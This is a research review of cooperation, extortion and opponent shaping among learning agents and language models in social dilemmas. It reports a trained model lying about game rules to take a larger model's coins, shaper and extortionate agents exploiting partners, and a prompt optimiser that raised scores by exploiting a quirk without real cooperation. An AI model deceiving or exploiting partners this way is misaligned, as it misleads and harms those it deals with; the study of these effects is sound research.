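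None of these studies varies network sharing and observation independently in the same game. Doing so would require four versions of the game, combining shared or separate networks with full or partial observation, each trained at several levels of exploration.

### Telling the two failures apart

An experimenter can begin by fixing the other agents' policies at cooperation, which removes the moving target problem, and training a single agent on its own reward. If the agent earns more by defecting, the group has an incentive problem. If it does not, the result is less certain, because the agent may have failed to learn a profitable way to defect. Hand-written policies help with this uncertainty. In the door-and-key task, a simple program that drops the key after opening its door would show what the learned policies are missing.

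The fixed agents should also explore as much as they did in training, since an agent may benefit from cooperating only when the others cooperate reliably.

If no agent would gain by defecting from a cooperating group, the experimenter can start every agent as a cooperator and let them all learn. If the group keeps cooperating, it probably failed before because it started in a basin of attraction that leads to defection, as in a Stag Hunt. If cooperation breaks down, the learning process is the likely cause.

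Changing the rewards is a less reliable test. If agents still fail when each receives the group's total reward, a conflict of interest cannot be the reason. But if a new reward restores cooperation, it may have worked by making learning easier, as the immediate penalties for inequality did in the experiments by Hughes and colleagues. Changing what agents observe can also be ambiguous, because agents that see one another's moves can begin to punish defection, which changes the incentives.

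The most useful measurement on Weng and Lee's grid would be the long-run earnings of a few permanent defectors placed among cooperators that explore at the training rate. If the defectors earn more than the cooperators they replaced had earned, at least part of the collapse is an incentive failure.

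## The repeated prisoner's dilemma between agents that adapt to each other

Agents that see one another's moves can punish defection, which can give even a purely selfish partner a reason to cooperate, without anyone having to change the agents' rewards or make them share. The mathematics is simple for two agents that meet repeatedly, but getting them to learn such behaviour is hard, because ordinary learners in fixed pairs often end up defecting.

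### Memory of a single round

Geng and colleagues analyse a repeated donation game in which each agent sees only what both agents did in the previous round. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each of the four possible outcomes of that round. The stability test is the same as in the two-state game.

An agent that follows the policy called grim trigger cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after anything else. If one of two such agents defects once, it earns b in that round and nothing afterwards, because neither ever cooperates again. Cooperating is therefore better if

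$$\frac{b-c}{1-\gamma} > b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma > \frac{c}{b}$$

This is also the condition for (C, D) in the two-state game. The memory of a defection has the same role here as the degraded environment in that game.

Win-stay, lose-shift, the policy that Bertrand's two agents learned, is more forgiving. It prescribes cooperation after matching moves and defection otherwise. A single defection leads to one round of mutual defection, after which both cooperate again. Only two rounds are affected, so the comparison is between (b − c) + γ(b − c) for cooperating and b for defecting:

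$$\gamma\,(b-c) > c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma > \frac{c}{b-c}$$

With b = 3 and c = 1, the thresholds are 1/3 and 1/2. The next table adds the effect of exploration, calculated with Geng's formulas.

| Policy | Cooperates after | Stable if exploration is rare | Stable if 10% of actions are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | nothing | always | always |
| **Grim trigger** | mutual cooperation | γ above 0.33 | γ between 0.39 and 0.97 |
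| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | matching moves | γ above 0.50 | γ above 0.65 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | the partner's cooperation | never | never |
| **Always cooperate** | everything | never | never |

Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for this game, starts with cooperation and then copies the partner's last move. Two patient agents that follow it cooperate until one makes a mistake, and game theorists count the pair as an equilibrium. It fails Geng's test because the test also covers what happens after an accidental defection. When an agent cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner, it lowers its own payoff by c now and raises it by b in the next round, whatever happened before. If γb exceeds c, the agent does better to cooperate even when its partner has just defected. At γ = 0.8, forgiving a single defection gives a return of 10, while retaliating gives only 6.1 because the two agents then take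 turns defecting forever. If γb is below c, the agent does better to defect even when its partner has just cooperated. In either case, copying the partner's last move is the worse choice after one of the two possible moves.

Tit-for-tat can still be a step toward cooperation. Geng and colleagues also simulated a population whose members learn which of 100 whole strategies to use. The population moved from constant defection through tit-for-tat to a version that forgives about a quarter of defections, and then cycled among several strategies while cooperation stayed close to 100%.

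In the main simulation, with b = 5 and γ = 0.999, pairs of agents that started out always defecting learned win-stay, lose-shift. Purely selfish agents can therefore reach a good joint outcome. But constant defection is also an attractor, and these pairs needed the random fluctuations from small batches to leave it.

### Anticipating how the partner will learn

An independent learner looks for the policy that earns the most reward against its partner's current behaviour, while a learning-aware agent also accounts for how its policy will change what the partner learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the method that started this line of work.

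Their payoffs are those of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, except that every reward is 2 lower. With the 2 added back, as in the figures below, mutual cooperation earns 1 per round and mutual defection earns 0. Suppose an agent is more likely to cooperate after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects, and call the difference in probability r. Each time the partner cooperates, it gives up 1 in that round and gains 2r on average in the next. With the discount factor they used, 0.96, the partner does better by cooperating if r exceeds 0.52. An agent that expects its partner to learn can therefore gain by increasing r, even if doing so wouldn't raise its reward against the partner's current policy.

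LOLA builds this reasoning into the policy update. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' parameters and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns, agent 1 changes its parameters by

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

The first added term is the ordinary update, with step size δ. In the second term, the gradient of V₁ with respect to θ₂ is the change in the partner's policy that would help agent 1 most. The double derivative measures how agent 1's policy changes the direction in which the partner learns. The factor η is the step size that agent 1's update assumes for the partner.

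| Pair | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| **Two independent learners** | 0.01 each |
| **LOLA and an independent learner** | 0.72 for LOLA, 0.46 for its partner |
| **Two LOLA agents** | 0.96 each |

In a separate set of 50 runs, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and independent learners 21%. The independent learners were less cooperative than the 21% suggests, since they earned only 0.02 per round. LOLA agents can settle on tit-for-tat even though it fails Geng's test, probably because their updates favor retaliation for its effect on the partner's learning, which the test leaves out.

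An agent using this method needs to know its partner's rewards and, in the basic version, the exact parameters of its partner's policy. It also has to estimate second derivatives, and these estimates are noisy for large networks. Foerster and colleagues tested a version that infers the partner's policy from its behaviour. They used a game in which two agents collect coins and hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. About 60% of the coins these agents picked up were their own colour, compared with about 80% for agents that could read each other's parameters.

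LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent's update assumes it can shape the other without adapting in return. Later methods are designed to keep the benefit of shaping the partner's learning with fewer requirements. The next section covers one of them, Advantage Alignment, for language models.

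### Extortion

The unequal rewards in the middle row of the table are a mild case of extortion. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does (recounted in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*). An extortionate strategy sets this relation so that its player's payoff is never smaller than the other's and may be larger.

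For example, with b = 2 and c = 1, an extortioner could cooperate 80% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. If the partner always cooperates, the partner earns 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6 per round and the extortioner earns 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. If the partner cooperates in only half the rounds, both amounts halve, and if it never cooperates, both earn nothing. The partner therefore earns the most by always cooperating, although the extortioner then earns twice as much as the partner and more than the 1 per round it would get from mutual cooperation.

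*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) found that learning-aware agents learn to extort ordinary learners, even if they start out always defecting. Two agents that had learned to extort ended up cooperating when they then trained against each other.

In the example, if two of these extortioners meet, the first defection by either one eventually leads both to defect and earn nothing. But each answers cooperation with cooperation 80% of the time, so an agent that cooperates once more gives up 1 and gets back 1.6 on average in the next round. Both can therefore gain by cooperating more, and both learn to do so. Neither goes back to cooperating less, because the other would still retaliate.

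Groups that contained both ordinary and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate, but groups of learning-aware agents alone stayed in mutual defection. According to Meulemans and colleagues, learning-aware agents learn the value of retaliation by watching a partner change its behaviour over several games, but other learning-aware agents update their policies too slowly to show any change. The same account explains why LOLA agents cooperate when they look only a few learning steps ahead, but all try to extort one another and earn little when they look many steps ahead.

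### Learning within a single game

The methods in these studies require either two kinds of agent or information about how an agent's partners learn. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removed both requirements. Its agents are small sequence models, neural networks that take the whole history of a game as input before choosing each move. Such a model can adapt to its partner during a game while its parameters stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning.

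Two agents play 100 rounds, again with b = 2 and c = 1. This game is harder than the one with b = 3, because c/(b − c) equals 1 and win-stay, lose-shift is unstable at every discount factor below 1. During training, each learning agent plays half its games against another learning agent. In the other half, it plays against a fixed strategy defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The agent is not told which kind of partner it has.

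Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods, standard independent actor-critic learning and a method they call predictive policy improvement. In the second, the sequence model learns to predict the moves and rewards of whole games. The agent uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, favours the moves that lead to more reward, and retrains the model on the games it then plays. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

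### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

To find out why, Weis and colleagues trained agents in separate stages. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent's strategy during the game and switch to the best reply. It needed this skill because no single policy does well against every random strategy.

They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, since an agent that looks for the best reply will cooperate if the other player makes cooperation the best reply. With predictive policy improvement, the extortioner earned about 0.9, slightly less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. With the actor-critic method, it earned about 1.25 through a more irregular pattern of play.

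Finally, two extortioners trained against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and the parameter updates between games made that cooperation last. In the full experiment, all of this happens at once. Each agent adapts to its partner within a game, as an ordinary learner does, and learns to shape its partner across games as its parameters change in response to how partners adapt.

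The last stage was less reliable with the actor-critic method. Pairs trained with it moved towards cooperation at first, but some later ended up in mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

Two further experiments removed parts of the training.

| Partners in training | Does the agent know who its partner is? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Half learners, half fixed strategies** | no | cooperation |
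| **Half learners, half fixed strategies** | yes | mutual defection |
| **Another learner only** | no | mutual defection |

The middle row shows the more informative of the two failures. These agents met the same variety of partners and played for the same rewards, but they were told in advance either the probabilities of a fixed partner's strategy or that the partner was another learner. They no longer had to work out whom they faced, so they could learn separate policies for fixed partners and for learners. Against a learner, they were then in the same situation as two independent learners. The bottom row fits the same explanation, although in that experiment the model used for predictive policy improvement also trained first on random moves instead of the original games.

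### How much depends on the choice of partners

These agents are selfish and nobody altered their rewards, but the researchers chose which partners they met. The experiments compare a pool in which half the partners use fixed strategies with a pool in which none do, so they don't show how small a share would be enough. Agents are also unlikely to meet partners drawn evenly from all possible strategies outside a simulation. Weis and colleagues are optimistic that the method will carry over to large models, because these already learn in context and train on a wide variety of behaviour.

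Changing partners can help much simpler learners too. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) simulated 1,000 agents that remember one round and adjust their strategies by following the gradient of their own payoff. Mutual cooperation gave each agent a payoff of 3, and mutual defection gave each a payoff of 1. When each agent kept the same partner, the average payoff ended slightly above 1. When agents changed partners at random after every learning step, the average payoff fell at first and then rose to 3. In a version where taking turns to exploit each other gave a higher payoff than steady cooperation, the population learned to take turns.

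McAvoy and colleagues found no simple rule for how many potential partners are enough, and small groups did not reliably reach the best outcome. Their agents also played about 10,000 rounds with each partner and calculated exact gradients, although the result held when agents instead tried small random changes to their strategies.

Weis's games last 100 rounds, which raises another doubt. Selfish agents should defect in the last round because they can't be punished afterward. If both will defect in round 100 anyway, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Weis and colleagues argue that 100 rounds are close enough to an endless game for networks this small, but a more capable learner might count the rounds and defect.

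### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, take a more direct route. Their agent sees only its own reward and estimates its partner's by putting itself in the partner's place. It learns a value Qᵢ(s, own action, other's action) from its own experience, along with a model that predicts the partner's response â to each action it might take. It then adds its own value function with the roles swapped:

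$$Q_i^{C} = Q_i(s, a_i, a_j) + \alpha\,Q_i\big(s, \hat a(a_i), a_i\big)$$

A second version, Q^D, subtracts the extra term instead of adding it. The agent trains a cooperative policy on the first version and a hostile policy on Q^D. The next table shows both versions for a single round with α = 1 and Morri's payoffs.

| Expected of the partner | Agent's action | Own reward | Partner's reward | Sum (Q^C) | Difference (Q^D) |
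|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation** | cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| **Cooperation** | defect | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Defection** | cooperate | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| **Defection** | defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The cooperative policy cooperates even with a defector, so a selfish partner can exploit it. To prevent this, the agent keeps a running total of how much less reward it gets from its partner's moves than it would expect if the partner followed the same cooperative policy. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total to zero and cooperates again. This behavior resembles tit-for-tat with some tolerance for lapses.

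Morri and colleagues paired this agent with one trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which did worst in their tests. They used the prisoner's dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 10. The player who names the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2.

| Game | Best possible total | Two PPO agents | Always-cooperative agent and PPO | Switching agent and PPO |
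|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 6 | 2 | 0.7 + 3.7 = 4.4 | 5.99 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 8 | 4 | 2.9 + 3.8 = 6.7 | 7.98 |
| **Traveler's Dilemma** | 20 | 14 | 4.9 + 8.5 = 13.4 | 16.8 |

In the last column, both agents were still learning. When the switching agent had finished training beforehand, the total in the Traveler's Dilemma rose to 19.3. Pairs that both used the cooperative policy also reached the best total in all three games, even when the two players had different payoffs.

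The agent learns from its own reward alone, but it is not purely selfish, because in its cooperative mode it maximises an estimate of both agents' returns, much like the altruistic agents in the river-cleaning experiments. The PPO learner in these pairs is selfish, so its behaviour is better evidence that retaliation can make cooperation serve an agent's own interest.

The method requires both players to have the same actions and roughly the same order of preferences, because otherwise swapping roles would give a misleading estimate. The agent must also see its partner's actions. The evidence on exploitation comes from only one kind of opponent. A partner that learned the threshold might gain by defecting now and then, depending on how long the punishment lasts.

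In a two-player version of Clean Up, switching helped less. Total reward averaged 14 for two PPO agents, 18 for the always-cooperative agent with PPO and 16 for the switching agent with PPO, with wide variation between runs. The switching agent tried to freeze its partner far more often, and the partner cleaned somewhat more. But a frozen agent cannot clean, so punishment also reduces the supply of apples.

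### When influence becomes exploitation

An agent that can steer a partner towards cooperation can also keep the larger share of the reward. In all these studies, agents came to cooperate equally when they could put similar pressure on each other, but partners that only adapted could be extorted.

People can learn to cooperate with an extortionate strategy. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which participants played against programs with either an extortionate or a generous strategy. When the game was long enough and participants knew they were facing a computer, the extortionate programs received higher payoffs than the generous ones. Participants eventually cooperated about equally often with both, and more than half of the extortionate programs had a higher average payoff than they would have had from mutual cooperation.

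The weaker agent sometimes earns more than it would have otherwise. The independent learner paired with LOLA earned 0.46 per round instead of 0.01. In the same two-player version of Clean Up that Morri and colleagues used, agents trained by Meulemans and colleagues got ordinary learners to do most of the cleaning, but those learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by other methods. In such cases social welfare rises but equality falls, so whether the outcome is better depends on which of the two is measured.

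### Why retaliation is harder in larger groups

Morri and colleagues limit their method to two players because only one opponent can then have defected, and the punishment affects only that opponent. Withholding contributions to a public good can't target the defector in this way. In the earlier example with five agents, a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 3, an agent gains 0.4 by withholding its contribution once. If everyone responds by withholding for a round, each agent loses 2, including the four that had contributed.

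Accidental defections make this worse. If each agent defects by mistake in 5% of rounds, at least one does so in 23% of rounds in a group of five and 64% in a group of 20. A group that retaliated every time would rarely cooperate, even if every initial defection were a mistake.

One agent's influence over the rest also shrinks as the group grows. In *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*, Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015) extended Press and Dyson's analysis to public goods games. They found that a single player can fix the total payoff of all the others if the group or the multiplier is small, but can't control what any particular defector receives.

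Punishment that targets one agent, such as a fine in Clean Up, does not harm the other agents. But the agent that imposes the fine loses some of its own reward while the whole group benefits, so punishing is itself a public good.

Reputation directs retaliation at the defector without a fine. Geng and colleagues model a population in which agents meet in random pairs and see a partner's reputation with probability q. An agent that defects saves c but gets a bad reputation. Its next partner notices with probability q and then withholds b. Cooperating with partners in good standing is therefore stable if

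$$\gamma\,q > \frac{c}{b}$$

With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, agents need to see reputations at least 37% of the time. In simulations with 100 agents, agents that started out always defecting learned to cooperate with partners in good standing. They had only this half of the policy to learn, because the simulation's rules made them defect against everyone else.

Under this simple rule, an agent that punishes a defector damages its own reputation. Geng and colleagues also examined eight norms that can excuse justified punishment. If reputations are almost always visible, cooperation is stable under all eight when γ exceeds c/b, the same condition as for grim trigger between two agents. But the agents still meet two at a time, as they do in McAvoy's population, so an agent can refuse to help a defector without harming anyone else, which agents that share one river or orchard cannot do.

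## Language models in social dilemmas, with and without further training

The agents in the earlier cases started out acting at random or with habits that experimenters had given them. A language model starts with what it learned from human text and its makers' training, which often includes a readiness to share. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that this readiness did not survive in any of their three games when models learned further from their own reward.

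### Three games for two players

One game is a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Language models' training data probably includes a lot about this game, so the researchers removed its name and called the actions A and B.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players can see all the values. Each player claims a number of each item, and if the claims exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims. The pair earns the most if every item goes to the player who values it more.

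Trust-and-Split adds conversation. The players divide ten coins, and each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Each player sends one message before both make their claims, and afterwards both see the hands and claims.

If the player with the losing hand always claims nothing, the winner gets 100 and the loser 0, so each averages 50 per round. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. The player with the losing hand is therefore the one tempted to claim everything, which would gain it 5 and make its partner lose 50. In an endless game, the threat of never sharing again would make sharing worthwhile at any discount factor above 0.18. The models were trained with a discount factor of 0.96.

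### Greed after training

The researchers trained small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with four to eight billion parameters. A copy of the model played each side and learned only from its own reward. The training method, a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), runs several games with the same random events, such as the same item values. It then reinforces a player's actions in a game if the player earned more there than its average in the others.

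In the disguised dilemma, every model began above the greedy payoff of 1 per round and gradually fell to it. In the two splitting games, only the Qwen models did better than greedy players, and only briefly. The Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and went straight to greedy play. Initial cooperation is therefore clear only in the simplest game, but training led to greedy play in all three. In Split No-Comm, the models learned to claim as much as possible of every item, including those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

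A greedy model gains very little in Trust-and-Split. Piche and colleagues also trained models on the sum of both players' rewards, and pairs of these cooperators earned 49.9 each. When a greedy model played a cooperator, it earned 50.6 and the cooperator earned 17.5. The greedy model therefore earned 0.7 more than it would have by cooperating, while its partner earned about 32 less, but it was trained only on its own reward.

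A trained model can also exploit a much larger one. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters was trained by playing Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which was not trained and ran at low thinking effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model's reward began to rise as the large one's fell. Sometimes the small model lied about the rules. When it had scissors against rock, for example, it would say that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning to calculate the split and accepted the claim. GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, accepted similar claims in a single training run. The researchers did not report tests at higher effort, so more thinking might have protected both models.

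### Advantage Alignment

Learning-aware agents can avoid mutual greed, but LOLA is impractical for language models because its cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues adapted a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment, which changes only the credit that each action receives:

$$C_t^1 = A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\,A_t^2\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k^1$$

A¹ₜ is agent 1's advantage, or how much more it earned from round t onward than in the comparison games. A²ₜ is the same quantity for its partner. The sum is over agent 1's earlier advantages, with more weight on recent rounds. β sets the strength of the added term.

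The sign of the sum determines how the agent treats its partner. Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9, and an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its partner. If the agent has been doing well and the sum is 1, the credit is −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 1 = 0.8, so the agent learns to help. If it has been doing badly and the sum is −1, the credit is −2.8, so it learns to withhold help. A partner that receives help only after treating the agent well can learn to treat it well.

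Training requires the partner's advantages, so it needs access to both players' rewards. The finished model needs only its own observations when it plays.

The table shows average rewards per round for Qwen models in the two splitting games. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and greedy players were simple hand-written programs.

| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| **Two greedy agents** | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
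| **Two Advantage Alignment agents** | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| **Advantage Alignment and greedy** | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| **Advantage Alignment and cooperator** | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| **Cooperator and greedy** | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

Pairs trained with Advantage Alignment reached about 86% of the best possible total in Split No-Comm. They lost only a little to greedy opponents, whereas cooperators lost heavily. They also exploited partners that cooperated unconditionally, so their cooperation is reciprocal rather than altruistic. New selfish models trained against frozen copies of these agents learned to cooperate because greedy play no longer gave them a higher return.

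Training was less reliable than these averages suggest. Two of the eight runs in each splitting game ended with the models acting greedily, and in these runs the models often stopped following the required answer format. A different model, Olmo 3 7B, failed in all three of its runs. If β is too large, an agent can also increase the added term by doing badly itself, since the product of two negative advantages is positive.

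The added term was necessary in all three games, because without it every run ended in greedy play. Split No-Comm also required training against earlier versions of the model. Instructing a model to play tit-for-tat, without further training, produced similar behaviour in the disguised dilemma but not reliable cooperation in the splitting games.

### Shaping for profit or for cooperation

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, gave one model an advantage in influencing another. Both were copies of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, trained by proximal policy optimisation. The ordinary learner updated after every 20-round game. The other copy, called the shaper, updated only after five such games and received a running tally of past outcomes. Its total reward therefore depended on how its partner's behaviour changed from one game to the next.

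| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, extra reward for the shaper** | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper started out cooperative, then cooperated just enough to keep its partner cooperating, and then slowly withdrew its cooperation. Its partner ended up with 0.10 per round, although constant defection would have earned it at least 1. Cooperation is the victim's best reply to ordinary extortion, but it wasn't here, so the partner's loss was partly a learning failure.

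The shaper used the same method to lead its partner to the better equilibrium of the Stag Hunt, where their interests coincided. In the prisoner's dilemma, it led its partner to mutual cooperation only when the researchers raised its reward for that outcome above its reward for any other. Shaping a partner's learning can therefore be good or bad for the group, depending on what the shaper gains. These experiments used a single small model that could answer only with one-word moves, so it influenced its partner through its actions, not by persuading it.

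### Paying to protect a partner

An experimenter can also test whether a model responds to incentives without training it further, by changing the payoffs and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, did this with a game in which each agent has to choose from a set of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the agent's partner can find out which one, by giving up a local reward of 0.35 and losing a further amount k for the query. The partner can then post a warning.

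In the simplest test, a scripted partner does everything else correctly, so the team earns a reward of 1 if the model makes the query and nothing if it doesn't. If the model receives a share α of that reward, its gain from the query is

$$\alpha - 0.35 - k$$

With k = 0.1, the query benefits the model only if its share exceeds 0.45, although the team as a whole gains at any share.

Three of five large models followed this boundary closely. GPT-5.6 Sol never made the query just below the boundary and always made it just above. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched near the boundary, though Opus made 46% of the queries that would leave it with a net loss. Fable 5 made 98% of such queries. All five models could almost always work out which action gave them the higher reward, so miscalculation does not explain these queries. In some of their explanations, Fable and Opus acknowledged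 the private loss and put the partner's safety first.

Willingness to help in this test did not carry over to the full game, in which both agents make queries, write warnings and use them. Pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time and pairs of Opus 78% of the time. Fable made the query 27% of the time and never succeeded as a team, partly because many of its answers had the wrong format.

Malenfant also used an automatic method that rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score. Team success for Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 22% to 100%, while its use of queries fell from 51% to 0.3%. The rewritten instructions relied on the fact that the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, so the agents could succeed without helping each other. When Malenfant removed that regularity, success fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero.

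### Six players and a possible catastrophe

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of cooperation that doesn't depend on incentives. It uses a collective-risk game that other researchers designed to study climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what the others put in. Players keep their remaining units if the pool reaches 120; otherwise, a catastrophe destroys them all with probability p.

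An equal split of the target is 20 units each. A group that pays it keeps 20 per player for certain, while a group that pays nothing keeps 40 per player with probability 1 − p. Paying is therefore better for the group if

$$20 > 40(1-p) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At p = 0.9, a player whose five partners each pay 20 keeps 20 if it does the same, but can expect to keep only 4 if it pays nothing. If the others pay nothing, the player can't reach the target alone, so any payment is wasted. The game therefore has a good equilibrium and a bad one when the risk is high, like the Stag Hunt. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for everyone to pay nothing, which is also the best outcome for the group.

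The experiments consisted of 3,950 games with five language models, each from a different company. In the first set of games, six copies of one model played at eleven levels of risk. The table shows the average total that each player paid, first under the standard instructions and then under instructions that state a selfish goal.

| Model | No risk | 10% and 90% risk, averaged | Selfish goal, no risk | Selfish goal, 10% risk | Selfish goal, 90% risk |
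|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| **Best for the group** | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Under the standard instructions, four of the five models paid about as much with no risk of catastrophe as at any other risk level. The fifth, Luna, paid nothing when there was no risk, but about the same at 10% as at 90%. In the original experiment with people, half of the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%.

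A very cautious player might pay its share at 10% risk to avoid any chance of losing everything. Neither caution nor generosity can explain payments at zero risk, because they lower the player's own savings and help nobody. The standard instructions said that the group "must" reach the target and twice hinted at an equal split, but most payments at zero risk remained under neutral wording, and removing the hint didn't reduce any model's payments.

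Most models stopped paying at zero risk when the instructions said that only their own final cash mattered. But only Luna went from a small contribution at low risk to a full share at high risk. When asked separately whether paying or keeping the money gave the higher average payoff, Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their play stayed nearly the same.

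Groups of copies also lost money in ways that success rates don't show. Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game, but Gemini players ended with an expected 20 units each and Grok players with 5, because Grok kept paying long after the pool was full. Qwen reached the target in only 2% of games. Its players kept paying 2 units a round, then almost always paid nothing in the last round. Every group would have succeeded if each player had repeated its previous move.

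### Partners that never change and groups that mix

Huynh and colleagues then placed one model with five scripted partners. The model should keep everything if the partners always pay nothing, because the target is then out of reach, or if they always pay 4, because they then reach it by themselves. No model consistently did so. The best possible sequence of payments occurred in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the best reply happened to be an equal share.

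The models weren't told that their partners were following a script, so some early payments might have been a sensible way to encourage them. Payments made after the outcome was certain can't be justified this way. Claude, Gemini and Luna almost stopped paying at that point. With partners that paid nothing, Qwen paid another 12 units on average and Grok another 11.

The models did respond to their partners, though. In games with partners that paid fixed amounts, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what each model except Grok paid, while risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. For a player that always made the best reply, risk would explain half of the variation. Several models also took advantage of generous partners. Luna, for example, paid only 10.5 units when its five partners were copies of Grok.

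An exact equal split was fragile. Five copies of Gemini with one copy of Qwen reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. The other games usually failed because Qwen skipped the last payment and the Gemini copies had left no margin. Groups of Claude or Grok could absorb the missing payment because they paid more than they needed to, which looks wasteful in a group of copies but can protect a mixed group.

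### The fishery

Huynh and colleagues did not train reinforcement learners on their game, but a simulated fishery allows a comparison between such learners and language models. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the fishery as part of GovSim, a set of three resource-sharing games for language models. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and then talk, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons. Each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. Once the stock falls below 5 tons, nothing grows back.

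Most models of that time exhausted the resource in the first month or soon after. The best, GPT-4o, preserved it for all twelve months in 53% of runs across the three games. That figure fell to 33% when a selfish newcomer joined an established group. Conversation reduced overuse by 21%, and agents preserved the resource for longer when instructed to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

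*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) trained reinforcement learners on a version of the fishery without conversation. Independent Q-learners each tried to catch more than 45 tons from a full lake and emptied it in the first month, whether there were 5 or 200 of them. Each caught 20 tons, but could have caught 120 over a year with restraint.

A selfish learner can gain by overfishing once, because the other agents' restraint lets the lake recover. Suppose four of five agents follow the best common policy, under which each takes 10 tons from a full lake and lets a depleted one recover. The fifth takes 50 tons once, leaving 10 in the lake, and then follows the same policy. All five catch nothing for two months, take 5 tons each in the next, and return to 10 each after that. The greedy agent has caught 55 tons in four months instead of 40, so it gains even if it values future catches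 as much as present ones.

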